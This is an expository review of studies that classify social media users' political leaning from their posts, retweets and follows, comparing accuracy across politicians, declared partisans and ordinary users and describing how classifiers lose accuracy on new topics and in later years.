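Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, set out to measure how accuracy differs between declared partisans and ordinary users. Ruths had reported 93% accuracy in an earlier paper with Zamal and Liu, and he and Cohen admit they had assumed such figures applied to Twitter users in general. In May 2012 they collected up to 1,000 recent tweets from each person in three groups of Americans.

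The easiest group to label was 397 governors, senators and representatives, whose parties are listed on official websites. To find declared partisans, Cohen and Ruths searched American users' profiles for the words "Republican", "Democrat", "conservative" and "liberal", then read the profiles to remove people who had written things like "Can't stand liberals!" That left 1,837 users.

Cohen and Ruths started with 10,000 Americans whose profiles mentioned no party and no partisan hashtag. They kept those who had tweeted about politics and called them "politically modest". Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then read the tweets and judged each user's side. Nobody would read 1,000 tweets per user for the few cents that such work pays, so the workers saw at most ten political tweets from each user.

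Cohen and Ruths found those ten tweets by searching only for neutral political hashtags, because tags such as #tcot would have selected people who had already declared their side in the text given to the classifier. To define neutral tags, they took every tag that the politicians had used more than 50 times and classed it as partisan if Democratic and Republican uses differed by at least 75, and as neutral otherwise. Because the rule uses a difference in counts and not a ratio, a tag that Democrats used 60 times and Republicans never used would pass as neutral.

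Cohen and Ruths had five workers judge each of 1,500 users as Republican, Democrat or unknown, and kept a user if at least three workers chose the same party. Their table lists 262 such users, although their text gives 327. They then trained and tested a classifier within each group, using each party's most distinctive words, phrases, hashtags and mentions, and habits such as how often a user retweeted. The column for the larger party below is calculated from the group sizes.

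| Group | Users | Accuracy if every label is the larger party | Classifier's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politicians | 397 | 51% | 91% |
| Declared partisans | 1,837 | 53% | 84% |
| Modest users | 262 | 60% | 68% |

The classifier beat a constant guess by 40 points for politicians but by only 8 for modest users, whose posts contained few political cues. The tag #obamacare ranked fifth among politicians' hashtags, 128th among declared partisans' and 4,113th among modest users'. Republicans and Democrats also wrote about more similar topics in the less political groups, with an overlap of 37% among politicians, 48% among declared partisans and 61% among modest users.

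Cohen and Ruths also trained the classifier on each group and tested it on the others. They do not label the axes of their table, so the version below assumes the usual layout, with training groups in rows.

| Trained on | Tested on politicians | Tested on declared partisans | Tested on modest users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politicians | 91% | 72% | 66% |
| Declared partisans | 62% | 84% | 69% |
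| Modest users | 54% | 57% | 68% |

The three classifiers relied on mostly different features. Cohen and Ruths measured the overlap between each pair by dividing the number of features both classifiers used by the number that either used. The overlap was 18% for politicians and declared partisans, 23% for declared partisans and modest users, and 9% for politicians and modest users. For two lists of 100 features, a 9% overlap means about 17 in common.

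The paper is often cited as a warning against using classifiers on new kinds of user, but its text describes worse results than its table shows. Cohen and Ruths write in the introduction that a classifier trained on politicians was right for only 11% of modest users, and later that the transferred classifiers did "profoundly worse than even a random classifier". Every figure in their table is above 50%. The 11% is also implausible because swapping the labels of a two-way classifier with 11% accuracy would make it 89% accurate.

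If the table's rows are the training groups, as is usually assumed, all three classifiers had similar accuracy on modest users, who mention politics only occasionally (66%, 69% and 68%), and training on such users did not help. If the columns are the training groups, a classifier trained on politicians scored 54% on modest users, which is worse than labelling everyone a Democrat. Either way, accuracy above 90% on politicians is no reason to expect more than about 70% on modest users.

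### Human readers as judges

The 68% depends on the crowd workers as well as the classifier, because it counts agreement with their judgments. Readers don't agree with each other all that well, even when the task looks simple. Pelrine and colleagues asked two graduate students in political science to read the profiles of about 2,000 users, all of which contained words such as "conservative", "Trump", "liberal" or "Biden". The students' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.796. Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

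κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of profiles on which the two specialists agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by guessing. If the two parties are equally common, p_e is one half, so a kappa of 0.796 means the specialists agreed on about 90% of profiles, all from people who had written party words in their own descriptions.

Crowd workers find it much harder to label users from ten tweets with neutral hashtags. In the study by Cohen and Ruths, about four fifths of the 1,500 users did not get three votes for the same party. Cohen and Ruths dropped these users, which probably made the modest group easier to classify than the population it came from.

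Readers can also agree on a label and all be wrong. In *Real Men Don't Say "Cute"*, which Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues cite against such labels, Carpenter and colleagues (2016) looked for words that mislead readers about a writer's gender, age, education or politics. Readers often guessed correctly, but they gave too much weight to words that fitted a stereotype.

Such errors can make measured accuracy too high or too low. If 15% of the workers' labels were wrong at random, a classifier with true accuracy a would agree with the labels in a share 0.85a + 0.15(1 − a) of cases, so an observed 68% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 76%. If the workers and the classifier shared a stereotype, for example that people who tweet about prayer are Republicans, they would agree in cases where both were wrong, and the true accuracy would be below 68%. Finding out which happened would require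 asking the users themselves.

### Users who described their own politics

Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues tested classifiers on survey participants who had placed themselves on a seven-point scale, and on 13,651 users whom the researchers had labelled by the politicians they followed. In the survey sample, they tested three pairs of groups separately: very conservative against very liberal users, conservative against liberal, and moderately conservative against moderately liberal. These two-way tests excluded users who called themselves simply moderate.

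The table gives the AUC of a logistic regression that used only counts of political words and names. The diagonal values, where a classifier trains and tests on the same kind of user, come from cross-validation, which tests every user with a classifier trained on other users. The caption in Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues' paper puts the training sets in the columns, but their discussion makes sense only if the training sets are in the rows.

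| Trained on | Very conservative v. very liberal | Conservative v. liberal | Moderately conservative v. moderately liberal | Followers of politicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very conservative v. very liberal | .785 | .657 | .589 | .928 |
| Conservative v. liberal | .739 | .679 | .593 | .920 |
| Moderately conservative v. moderately liberal | .727 | .636 | .590 | .891 |
| Followers of politicians | .766 | .677 | .625 | .972 |

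If a classifier's scores form bell curves of equal width in two groups of equal size, its best possible accuracy at a given AUC is Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC)/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Under these assumptions, an AUC of .972 corresponds to about 91% accuracy, .785 to about 71%, and .590 to about 56%. The classifier would therefore do little better than chance on moderates, and it would mislabel nearly three in ten even of the people who call themselves very conservative or very liberal.

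The scores vary much more across the columns, which show who is being labelled, than across the rows, which show who the classifier was trained on. Followers of politicians are easy to label even for a classifier trained only on moderates (.891), and moderates are hard for every classifier. The classifier trained on followers was the best of the four at separating moderates, perhaps because it had far more training data, but it scored only .625. Better training data can't help much when the people being labelled write hardly anything that differs between the two sides. When Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues added all the followers to the survey users' training data, the AUC for the two extreme groups rose only from .785 to .789.

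Political words carried over between samples much better than general vocabulary. With 500 clusters of related words covering every subject, a classifier trained on survey users and tested on followers reached AUCs of only .66 to .71. Everyday words associated with a political leaning in one sample were often not associated with it in the other.

Classifiers that had to name the exact point on the seven-point scale did even worse. Always choosing the most common answer would be right for 19.6% of users, and plain logistic regression was right for 22.2%. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues trained seven classifiers together, one for each point, with a penalty when groups treated as similar had very different word weights. Treating groups on the same side as similar raised accuracy to 26.2%, and letting the data decide which groups were similar raised it to 27.6%. The classifier still put nearly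 three quarters of users at the wrong point, but most of its errors were only one point off, so it did learn something about the scale.

They also predicted position on the scale as a number, again without the outright moderates. When they combined all the kinds of language they had measured, the correlation between predicted and reported position was .369, which accounts for about 14% of the variation between users. That may be enough to compare the averages of large groups, but it isn't enough to say where any one person stands.

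### Text compared with retweets and follows

In early studies, network features predicted political leaning better than words did, but each team tested on its own users. Pelrine and colleagues compared the main methods on a common dataset. They collected the tweets of 14,112 Americans around the 2020 election whose profiles contained party or candidate words. Two students labeled about 2,000 profiles to provide reference labels, and a third settled disagreements. The team removed 70 people it could not place, such as independents. The classifiers did not see the profiles. The team first compared the methods on the 655 users who had the data needed for every method.

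One of their own methods, label propagation, starts with a network of users linked by, for example, retweets, in which some users already have a party label. Each unlabelled user takes on the mixture of labels among the accounts they are linked to, then passes the result on. After a few rounds, almost everyone connected to a labelled user has a label too. The table compares label propagation with two text classifiers and with Barberá's method, which estimates ideology from the political accounts a person follows.

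| What the method uses | Accuracy on the same 655 users | Accuracy on all users it can label | Share of users it can label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tweets, with a fine-tuned language model (RoBERTa-base) | 97.5% | 95.7% | 100% |
| Tweets, with a list of political words | 92.4% | 84.7% | 100% |
| Retweets (label propagation) | 97.2% | 95.7% | 91% |
| Accounts followed (label propagation) | 96.5% | 94.8% | 94% |
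| Accounts followed (Barberá's method) | 96.4% | 94.6% | 93% |
| Hashtags (label propagation) | 92.6% | 90.4% | 75% |
| Mentions (label propagation) | 91.0% | 87.8% | 92% |

Here, classifiers that use text are at least as accurate as those that use the network. RoBERTa is a neural network already trained on a large body of general English text, so it can use whole phrases instead of counting words, and these users were tweeting during an election that most of them cared about. The choice between text and retweets depends mostly on computing time and data collection. Label propagation took about a second, while the text models took between six and fifteen hours on a powerful graphics processor. Through Twitter's data service at the time, the team could fetch the tweets of about 343 users in fifteen minutes, but the follow lists of only about 14.

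Combining retweets with followed accounts gave 97.1%, no better than retweets alone. *Retweet-bert*, which combines the text of users' profiles with the retweet network, reached a similar average F1 score of 96% to 97% on two Twitter datasets.

These accuracies are about as high as any in the field, but they describe people who announce their politics. Accuracy is lower for other people, as tests of one method on different users show most clearly. Barberá's method was 96% accurate on the 655 declared partisans, but it had been 78% accurate on about 42,000 users whose party registration Barberá had found in public records. Pelrine and colleagues reported a similar drop in a 2022 draft of their study. Their best methods reached 90% accuracy on declared partisans, but their methods ranged from 74.7% to 81.8% on 280 Twitter users matched to voter files from five states and Washington, DC. Barberá's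 method was 81.3% accurate on the same 280 users.

Some of those errors may come from out-of-date party registrations. But the 280 were not typical users either. They had all tweeted about the election, and the test included only people who had retweeted, quoted and mentioned others and used hashtags.

The reference labels also affect a classifier's score. Label propagation on retweets was 89.8% accurate on declared partisans in the draft and 97.2% in the final study. Between the two versions, the team resolved the students' disagreements, removed the people they couldn't place and improved the training labels. Much of the seven-point gain probably came from that work. Party words in a profile are a poor guide unless someone reads them in context, because "Trump" may follow "I hate". About 30% of the labels the team first assigned by keyword did not match the students' judgments.

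Some accounts had also disappeared before the team could collect their tweets, and most of them were Republican. Judging by their profiles, 1,824 of the suspended accounts were Republican and 439 Democratic, and 1,857 of the deleted accounts were Republican and 543 Democratic. The test is therefore less informative about Republicans whom Twitter removed after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021 or who left on their own initiative.

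With network data, classifiers transferred from politicians to the public much better than Cohen and Ruths had found. Label propagation that started only from politicians' parties correctly labelled 96.5% of the public using followed accounts, 95.7% using retweets, 82.1% using hashtags and only 58.2% using mentions. Politicians mention their opponents to attack them, so a mention is weak evidence of which side a person is on. Following and retweeting mean much the same thing for politicians as for the public.

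Classifiers can be much less accurate when they must also identify users in the centre. POLITICS, a language model that Liu and colleagues trained on news articles from outlets of known leaning, correctly labelled fewer than half of Twitter users when it had to choose between left, centre and right. When Pelrine and colleagues fine-tuned it to tell declared Republicans from declared Democrats, it was 97.8% accurate, the best of all the methods they compared. They name independents and apolitical users as a gap in their study.

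### How many posts a classifier needs

Most classifiers in these studies learned from hundreds or thousands of tweets per person, more than most people write. Volkova and colleagues studied how few tweets a classifier needs. They used three samples of Americans: 1,031 users who followed the 2012 presidential and vice-presidential candidates of only one party, 270 users from Maryland, Virginia and Delaware who stated a party in their profile, and 371 users from the directory-based data of Zamal, Liu and Ruths.

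A standard classifier using people's own tweets was 72% accurate for the followers of candidates, 57% for the regional sample and 89% for the directory users, although a comparison in the text implies about 75% for the last group. The directory users had supplied about 1,000 tweets each and the others about 200. The regional users were the hardest to label even though they had all declared a party. Volkova and colleagues had chosen them as a less politically active group, and people who declare a party in their profile do not necessarily tweet about politics.

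To find out when a classifier has seen enough, they updated its estimate after every tweet with Bayes' rule. For a user with tweets t₁ to t_k, the probability of being Republican is

p(R | t₁, …, t_k) = P(R) ∏ p(tᵢ | R) / [P(R) ∏ p(tᵢ | R) + P(D) ∏ p(tᵢ | D)]

where P(R) and P(D) start at one half, and p(tᵢ | R) is the probability that a Republican would write the tweet tᵢ. Small hints add up quickly. Suppose each tweet is only 2% more likely to come from a Republican than from a Democrat. After 10 tweets the probability is 55%, after 100 it is 88%, and after 250 it is over 99%.

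In their data the estimates usually settled after roughly 100 tweets, though the regional users needed more than 250. These figures are optimistic because the rule treats every tweet as independent evidence, when a user's fiftieth tweet about the same church adds much less than the first. The settling point also measures the classifier's confidence more than its correctness. Volkova and colleagues report an accuracy of .995 for this method on the followers of candidates, compared with .72 for the standard classifier, but an improvement that large is probably due in part to how they scored it.

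Volkova and colleagues cite an estimate that 85% of Twitter users post less than once a day. Even a user who tweets once a day needs more than three months to write 100 tweets and more than eight months to write 250. With a required accuracy of 75%, the method could label 100 Republican followers of candidates, about a fifth of that group, within 3.6 hours. Labelling 100 Republicans in the directory sample took 20 weeks because those users tweeted far less often.

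Other people's tweets can also help predict a user's leaning. Volkova and colleagues found that 200 tweets from each of ten accounts that a user followed, mentioned or retweeted gave better predictions than 2,000 tweets by the user. For the regional sample, accuracy rose from 57% to 67% with tweets from the accounts that users mentioned. Adding accounts helped more than adding tweets per account. For example, five tweets from each of ten accounts worked better than 50 tweets from one. A classifier can therefore assign a leaning to someone who has never posted, as long as that person's connections are public.

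### Countries with more than two parties

In nearly all these tests, a classifier chooses between two American parties. *Does Twitter know your political views?* (Baran, Kajstura and colleagues, 2022) instead covers five Polish parties. The researchers labelled each of 9,837 users with the party whose politicians' tweets that user had liked most often. For the test set, three annotators read all the public information about each user, including posts, images and followers. The annotators agreed fairly well (0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the labels based on likes matched their majority decisions 95% of the time.

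Baran and colleagues then trained a Polish language model to predict the party from a single tweet. It was right 64% of the time, but performance varied widely between parties. The F1 score was 0.76 for the governing party, Law and Justice, and 0.65 for the main opposition party, Civic Platform. It was 0.36 for the far-right Confederation, 0.21 for The Left, and 0.12 for the centrist Poland 2050, which the model rarely predicted. Small parties supply fewer training examples, and the model most often confused parties with similar views.

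When the model labelled each user by the most common prediction across 13 tweets, its accuracy rose to 85%. The authors present this as a warning about privacy, since 13 posts are not many. But they had kept only tweets containing hashtags or keywords for disputed subjects, such as abortion or the European Union, and the 85% applies to users whose likes clearly favoured one party's politicians. For 33 users whose likes were spread more evenly, accuracy was considerably lower, though still above 50%. The model reached only 35% on professional politicians, who, as in the American data, write differently from their supporters.

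Pelrine and colleagues classified Twitter users by their support for five Canadian parties around the 2021 election. The best method, which combined retweets and mentions, was 76.5% accurate. Label propagation on the same links was 76.0% accurate, rising to 87.2% when the team grouped the parties into left and right. So a good part of the difficulty lay in telling neighbouring parties apart, such as the Liberals and New Democrats. The team also had only a 1% sample of election tweets and no follow lists, and having fewer tweets per person lowered accuracy.

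## How classifiers fare on new topics and in later years

A classifier's published accuracy usually comes from held-out posts similar to its training posts. Campaigns and pollsters then apply it to posts on other subjects, and always to later ones. Transfer is how well a classifier works on users, topics or years other than those it was trained on, and temporal drift is the loss of accuracy as the time since the training posts grows. Cohen and Ruths showed that accuracy is lower for ordinary users than for politicians. Accuracy also falls when the kind of text or the year changes, in some tests to the level of guessing.

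### Speeches, opinion websites and wikis

In *The Perils of Classifying Political Orientation From Text*, Yan, Lavoie and Das tested whether a classifier that distinguishes liberals from conservatives in one kind of American political writing also does so in another. They built three datasets. The first contained speeches from the Congressional Record from 2005 to 2014, each labelled with the speaker's party. The second contained articles from the liberal website Salon and the conservative website Townhall. The third contained pages on American politics from two volunteer-written online encyclopedias, Conservapedia and its liberal rival RationalWiki.

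Their main classifier was a logistic regression on pairs of adjacent words, weighted by TF-IDF. They trained and tested it on texts from the same year and averaged the scores across years, so changes in the news between years could not lower them. The table gives the AUC, for which 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Trained on | Tested on Congress | Tested on Salon and Townhall | Tested on the two wikis |
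| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Congress | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Salon and Townhall | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| The two wikis | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Each classifier did well on the kind of text it was trained on and poorly on the others. A neural network did no better overall. Yan and colleagues also tried a method designed for this problem, which looks for features that two kinds of text share. It raised the score for training on text from Congress and testing on the news sites from 0.67 to 0.69, and no other pairing scored above 0.60.

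They then used each of the three classifiers as a researcher might, to rank Wikipedia's 500 most active administrators from liberal to conservative by everything they had added to articles on American politics. The rankings were almost unrelated, with rank correlations between −0.07 and 0.01. The administrator whom the Congress classifier ranked most liberal came 282nd in the news classifier's ranking and 487th in the wiki classifier's. A researcher using only one of these classifiers would have had no sign of this problem.

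Yan and colleagues considered two explanations for the low scores. The classifiers might have memorised quirks of their training texts, or the labels might mean different things in the three datasets. Using only word pairs that occurred at least five times in both kinds of text should have helped if memorising were the problem, but it lowered the scores further. Adding labelled speeches to the news articles used for training should have done no harm if "liberal" meant the same thing everywhere. But once the training data included at least a tenth of the articles, the speeches made the classifier worse at telling Salon from Townhall. They concluded that being a Democrat in a debate and writing for Salon are different concepts, even though most Americans would call both liberal.

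This conclusion is probably right, but the second test is weaker than it looks. The speeches greatly outnumbered the articles (in 2012 there were 15,381 speeches and 2,010 articles), so a classifier trained on both may simply have fitted the speeches. The news labels also reflect more than ideology, because Yan and colleagues took only the articles that Salon had tagged "politics" but everything on Townhall. A classifier could therefore score 0.92 partly by recognising the subjects and house style of the two websites, which would explain both the high score within the dataset and the poor transfer to other data.

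Only the classifier trained on Congress and tested on the news sites had a useful score, and Yan and colleagues found a likely reason. They looked for three-word phrases that were new in a given year and appeared in both places. The typical phrase reached the news sites about two days after its first use in Congress. Politicians and partisan writers were therefore often using the same new phrases in the same year, and the classifier was tested on text from that year.

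### Newer language models on unfamiliar text

Models pretrained on large amounts of English text transfer only somewhat better than these word-counting classifiers. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (Volf and Simko, 2025) compared four models on 12 American datasets of news articles, tweets, party platforms, podcast descriptions and statements written by GPT-4. The best model when trained on one dataset and tested on the others was POLITICS, which Liu and colleagues had trained on political news. On the datasets that include a centre class, its average F1 score was 81 out of 100 on its training dataset and 46 on the others, where guessing would give about 33. On the two-class datasets, its score fell from 88 to 63, where guessing would give about 50.

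Training on many kinds of text helps more. Volf and Simko trained models on all but one of the datasets and tested them on the one left out. Scores on the left-out datasets averaged 64 for POLITICS and 66 for DeBERTa, a larger general model. On tweets by members of the two parties, DeBERTa scored 71 when trained without tweets and 82 when trained with them. The scores on left-out datasets are a little too high because Volf and Simko used part of the left-out dataset to decide when to stop training.

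Two of the news datasets shared 5,132 articles, or 80% of the smaller one, so a classifier trained on one and tested on the other would have appeared to transfer extremely well.

A German study suggests that a text's length affects accuracy as much as the choice of model does. In *Ideology Prediction of German Political Texts*, Schneider, Steuber and colleagues (2026) trained 13 models on speeches in the Bundestag, the German parliament, and on parties' answers to the Wahl-O-Mat voting quiz. They labelled each speech from the recorded reactions of the other parties, such as applause or heckling, and had a language model rewrite each text in several styles, including that of a tweet. They tested the three best models on 535,200 political tweets by members of parliament, with equal numbers from six parties. Accuracy was between 50% and 65% for short tweets and above 80% for tweets of 50 words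 or more. The lower range applies to most standard tweets, since their 280-character limit rarely leaves room for 50 words.

The model that is best on familiar text may not be best elsewhere. Schneider and colleagues also compared the models' average scores for 33 German newspapers with ratings from a survey, on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). EuroBERT-610m was third best on the familiar parliamentary and quiz texts, with an F1 score of 0.79, but its newspaper scores differed from the survey ratings by 0.42 on average, the largest error of the 13 models. Gemma-2-2b scored only 0.75 on the familiar texts but had the smallest error on newspapers, 0.19.

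### Training in one year and testing in another

Yan and colleagues also trained a classifier on Salon and Townhall articles from 2006 and tested it on articles from each later year up to 2014. The AUC was 0.87 for 2007 and declined as the test articles became more recent. Because the websites were the same, the decline came from changes in what the articles covered and how they were written. But the dataset had only 143 Townhall articles from 2006, a small training sample for predictions across eight years.

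In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) kept the test year fixed and varied the year of the training data. This is a cleaner test than training a classifier once and testing it on each later year, where a falling score could mean either that the classifier has aged or that the later year is harder. They kept the training sets roughly equal in size and averaged each result over five runs.

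They applied this design to eight tasks, one of which was to predict from a single tweet whether an American politician was a Democrat or a Republican. The tweets dated from 2015 to 2020. The classifier was GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which they trained further on labelled tweets from one year at a time. The table gives the F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for the first and last years.

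| Training year | Tested on 2015 tweets | Tested on 2020 tweets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | 91.4 | 48.4 |
| 2020 | 45.8 | 78.0 |

To summarise such results in one number, let S(s→t) be the score of a classifier trained on year s and tested on year t. Luu and colleagues define

D(s→t) = −[S(s→t) − S(t→t)] × sign(s − t)

The bracketed term is the score lost by training on a year other than the test year. The sign makes D negative when the training data are older than the test data and positive when they are newer, so the points fall roughly on one rising line. Without the sign, the loss would form a V around the test year, and a straight line fitted to a V can be flat. The slope of the best-fitting line is the average loss per year of mismatch, and the final measure averages these slopes over the test years.

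For political tweets the loss was 7.72 points a year, the largest of the eight tasks. The figures in the table give a similar average of 7.5 points a year. Classifiers trained on 2015 data lost 29.6 points on the 2020 test, or 5.9 a year, and those trained on 2020 data lost 45.6 points on the 2015 test, or 9.1 a year. Luu and colleagues describe the loss as up to 40 points over five years, which falls between the two losses in the table.

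Other tasks drifted less. Classifiers lost 5.46 points a year when deciding whether a news article came from Fox News, the *New York Times* or the *Washington Post*. They lost 0.96 when deciding whether a name in a tweet belonged to a person, an organisation or a place, and 0.26 when predicting the star rating of a restaurant review. The words that identify a party change much faster than the words that identify a place. The party and name tasks used tweets from similar years, but the party task drifted eight times as fast, so the general pace of change on Twitter cannot explain its loss.

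### How much of the loss was a change in party balance

In 2015, Republican tweets in the data outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. A classifier trained in 2015 therefore learned that most political tweets come from Republicans. After such a reversal, randomly guessing each party at its training-year rate, without reading the tweet, would score about 44. GPT-2 actually scored 45.8 and 48.4, so after five years it was getting very little from the words.

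Luu and colleagues did not separate the effect of the party balance from that of the language, but a rough calculation can estimate the first. It assumes that a classifier's outputs for the two parties form bell curves of equal width, and that words are equally informative in both years. If the classifier scores 78 when it knows the right balance, reversing a two-to-one balance would lower its score by about 5 points, and reversing a three-to-one balance would lower it by about 12. The actual loss on the 2020 tweets was about 30 points, so most of it must have come from changes in what the parties' tweets said.

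These tweets all came from politicians, whose language changes with their party's message. Luu and colleagues also removed independents, accounts that Twitter had suspended (including Trump's) and every politician who changed party between 2015 and 2020. Removing those who changed party keeps the labels right throughout, so none of the 7.72 points comes from people switching sides. A classifier used on the public would also have to deal with people whose leaning changes.

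### Smaller losses in Italy and on Reddit

Two other studies found much smaller losses. Fagni and Cresci (2022), in *Fine-Grained Prediction of Political Leaning on Social Media with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, studied 20,199 Italian Twitter users who had liked tweets by one of eight parties. They trained a model to recognise each party's tweets, used it to describe each user by the tweets that most resembled each party's, and grouped similar users into clusters. The method did not need labelled users, but to test it they labelled each user by the party whose tweets that user had liked.

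On a random test group, Fagni and Cresci measured an F1 score of 0.426 for the eight parties and 0.750 for three groups: the left, the right and the Five Star Movement, a populist party that refused to place itself on either side. On 5,524 users who had tweeted only after 15 August 2019, the scores were 0.388 and 0.721, or 9% and 4% lower.

This is weak evidence about drift over years, because the whole dataset runs from August to early October 2019. The news did change quickly in those weeks, as one government fell and another formed. But the rule sorted users rather than tweets, so people in the training group could also have tweeted after 15 August. It also separated different kinds of user, because Fagni and Cresci collected up to 200 of each person's latest tweets, and someone whose latest 200 all date from after 15 August was tweeting about four times a day.

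Röttger and Pierrehumbert (2021), in *Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification*, tested how well a model could tell which of five political Reddit forums a comment came from. The forums were for Trump supporters, conservatives, libertarians, the far left and general political discussion. Most users of the general forum leaned liberal. For each of the 36 months from March 2017 to February 2020, they trained a separate copy of BERT, a language model from Google, on 20,000 comments, and they tested every copy on every month. They took equal numbers of comments from each forum every month, so the balance of the classes never changed.

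Each result was compared with that of a control model trained on the same number of comments spread over all 36 months. On comments from December 2019, a model trained on comments from that month scored 3.0% above the control, and one trained on comments from April 2017 scored 8.3% below it. These are percentages of the control's score, which averaged about 43 out of 100, so the two models differ by roughly five points over 32 months, or a little under two points a year.

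| Study | What the classifier labels | Time between training and test | Approximate loss in F1 points (0–100 scale) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luu and colleagues | Single tweets by US politicians, two parties | Up to 5 years | 7.7 a year |
| Röttger and Pierrehumbert | Single Reddit comments, five forums | Up to 3 years | Just under 2 a year |
| Fagni and Cresci | Italian users with up to 200 tweets, eight parties | Weeks | 4 in all |

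The two drops in points are not quite comparable. Guessing among five forums gives an F1 score of about 20, so the model trained on data from the right month was only about 25 points above guessing, and the older model lost about a fifth of that advantage. The politicians' classifier started much further above guessing and lost nearly all of its advantage.

Several other differences favour the Reddit and Italian results. The balance of labels was fixed in the forum data but reversed in the politicians' tweets. Forum members also use slang and running jokes that can outlast a news story, while politicians write about current bills. Labelling a user from 200 tweets is also more reliable than labelling a single tweet, because some of the 200 will probably contain words whose meaning has not changed.

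Changes in class balance cannot fully explain why classifiers get worse over time. Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2022), in *Building for Tomorrow*, balanced the classes in every year of three datasets, none of which was about party, and still found that performance fell steadily as the time between training and test data grew. The decline was steeper on social media, where people write about anything, than in book reviews.

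### Four causes of drift

The simplest cause is that new topics bring words that were not in the classifier's training data. Röttger and Pierrehumbert found the last part of Brett Kavanaugh's name in 107 of 5,000 political comments from September 2018, during the fight over his nomination to the Supreme Court. The count fell to 67 in October, when the Senate confirmed him, and never exceeded nine a month after December. A classifier trained in the spring of 2018 had no useful weight for the name, and the weight in one trained that autumn was almost useless by the following summer. Talk about an event starts suddenly and fades slowly, so a model's training data usually includes some vocabulary from earlier events. This also explains why, on Reddit, models did better on months before their training data than on months after.

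Partisan vocabulary can change quickly, as it did during the 2012 presidential campaign. In *Quantifying Political Leaning from Tweets, Retweets, and Retweeters*, Wong, Tan and colleagues collected 119 million tweets about the campaign and listed the five most liberal and five most conservative hashtags around each of 12 events. After the Supreme Court upheld Obama's health insurance law in June, conservatives used #ObamaTax. After the vice-presidential debate in October, they used #BidenUnhinged and liberals used #WrongAgainRyan. Later that month conservatives used #notoptimal, a reference to Obama's description of the government's response to the Benghazi attack. Each of these four tags made the top five for only one event. Tags that only declare a side lasted much longer. The conservative #sgp was in the top five for eight of the 12 events, and the liberal #p2b for seven.

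Words that change sides hurt a classifier more than new words do, because it still gives them a large weight, now in the wrong direction. In Wong and colleagues' lists, #Resist44 was one of the most conservative hashtags in the autumn of 2012, because Obama was the 44th president. After Trump took office in January 2017, his opponents made #Resist a tag of the left. "Fake news" went the other way. In late 2016 it was mostly journalists' term for invented stories, many of them pro-Trump, and within a few months it was Trump's name for the journalists. "Obamacare" began as an insult, but the Obama campaign adopted it in March 2012, which may be why Hemphill and colleagues found some Democrats using the tag that year. These well-known cases don't show how common such reversals are. The politicians' data suggest that most of the loss in accuracy has another source. The old classifiers scored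 slightly above a guess based on the old party balance, and they should have scored well below it if many heavily weighted words had swapped parties.

Drift can also come from a change in who is posting, even if nobody changes the way they write. Wong and colleagues estimated the leaning of 232,000 Twitter users from the accounts they retweeted and tracked the daily mix of active users. In 10 of the 12 events, the share of liberals was higher on the first day because the events drew in people who did not usually tweet about politics. When it became clear that Obama had won, the share of liberals jumped as conservatives left the conversation. Törnberg's survey figures show a similar change in who posts on Twitter between 2020 and 2024.

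A change of this kind is the easiest to correct, provided that someone knows the new balance. In a logistic regression the weights can stay as they are, and only the constant b has to change:

b_new = b_old + log[(q / (1 − q)) / (p / (1 − p))]

Here p is the share of conservatives in the training data and q is their share among the people being labelled. If p is two thirds and q is one third, b falls by log 4, or about 1.39. But q has to come from a source other than the classifier, such as a survey, and few users of a classifier will have such a source for this month's posters on a particular platform.

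Migration between platforms changes the mix of users more permanently and can also remove the source of the labels. In June 2020, four months after Röttger and Pierrehumbert's data end, Reddit closed two of their five forums, the one for Trump supporters and the far-left one, for hosting content that promoted hate and violence. The members now wrote elsewhere, and the forums that had identified them could no longer supply new training comments. A classifier trained on a closed forum's comments can still label former members who kept using its jargon, but it will miss people who joined the same movement later. On X, where part of the liberal audience has left, the liberals who remain may also write differently from those who left.

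### Newer text, newer labels and newer models

Unlabelled text is easy to collect, so one way to update a classifier is to train its language model on recent posts before training it on the old labels. Luu and colleagues tried this with tweets. GPT-2 trained on labels from 2015 scored 48.4 on tweets from 2020, and 50.8 when it was also trained on unlabelled tweets from 2020 beforehand. With labels from 2020 and no additional unlabelled text, it scored 78.0. The newer unlabelled text recovered 2.4 of the 29.6 points lost by using the old labels.

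Röttger and Pierrehumbert found that training BERT on a million news comments from the same month as the test made it better at filling in missing words in political comments from that month. But on the forum task it scored 46.1, compared with 46.0 after training on comments from all months. Names accounted for 37% of the improvement in filling in words, though they made up only 5% of the missing words. Two thirds of the word pieces that improved most were used in more than one of the five forums. When Trump dismissed his secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, in March 2018, for example, one user in the general politics forum felt sympathy for him, while one in the Trump forum called him a globalist and worse. Training on news comments had taught the model who Tillerson was, but not which side was saying what about him.

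New labels work better, and researchers can sometimes get them without paying anyone to read posts. Schneider and colleagues propose retraining their models from time to time on new parliamentary records, using the parties' reactions as labels. This would keep the models up to date with politicians' language, but it would help with ordinary users only to the extent that they talk like politicians.

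Large language models can classify a post from a written prompt, which offers another way to avoid relying on old labels. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and Chhabra (2025) included a few labelled examples in the prompt, balanced between the classes. On three datasets of American news articles and YouTube videos, this method clearly outperformed both the same kind of model without examples and older classifiers trained on labelled data. Haroon and colleagues list failure to adapt to changing politics among the weaknesses of older methods. With theirs, a user could replace the examples every week, which is much less work than labelling thousands of new posts. But news articles and videos are longer than most posts, and the study also found that telling the model the source changed its answer. Some of the method's success may therefore depend on information about outlets that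 the model learned in training, which would not help it classify an unknown user.

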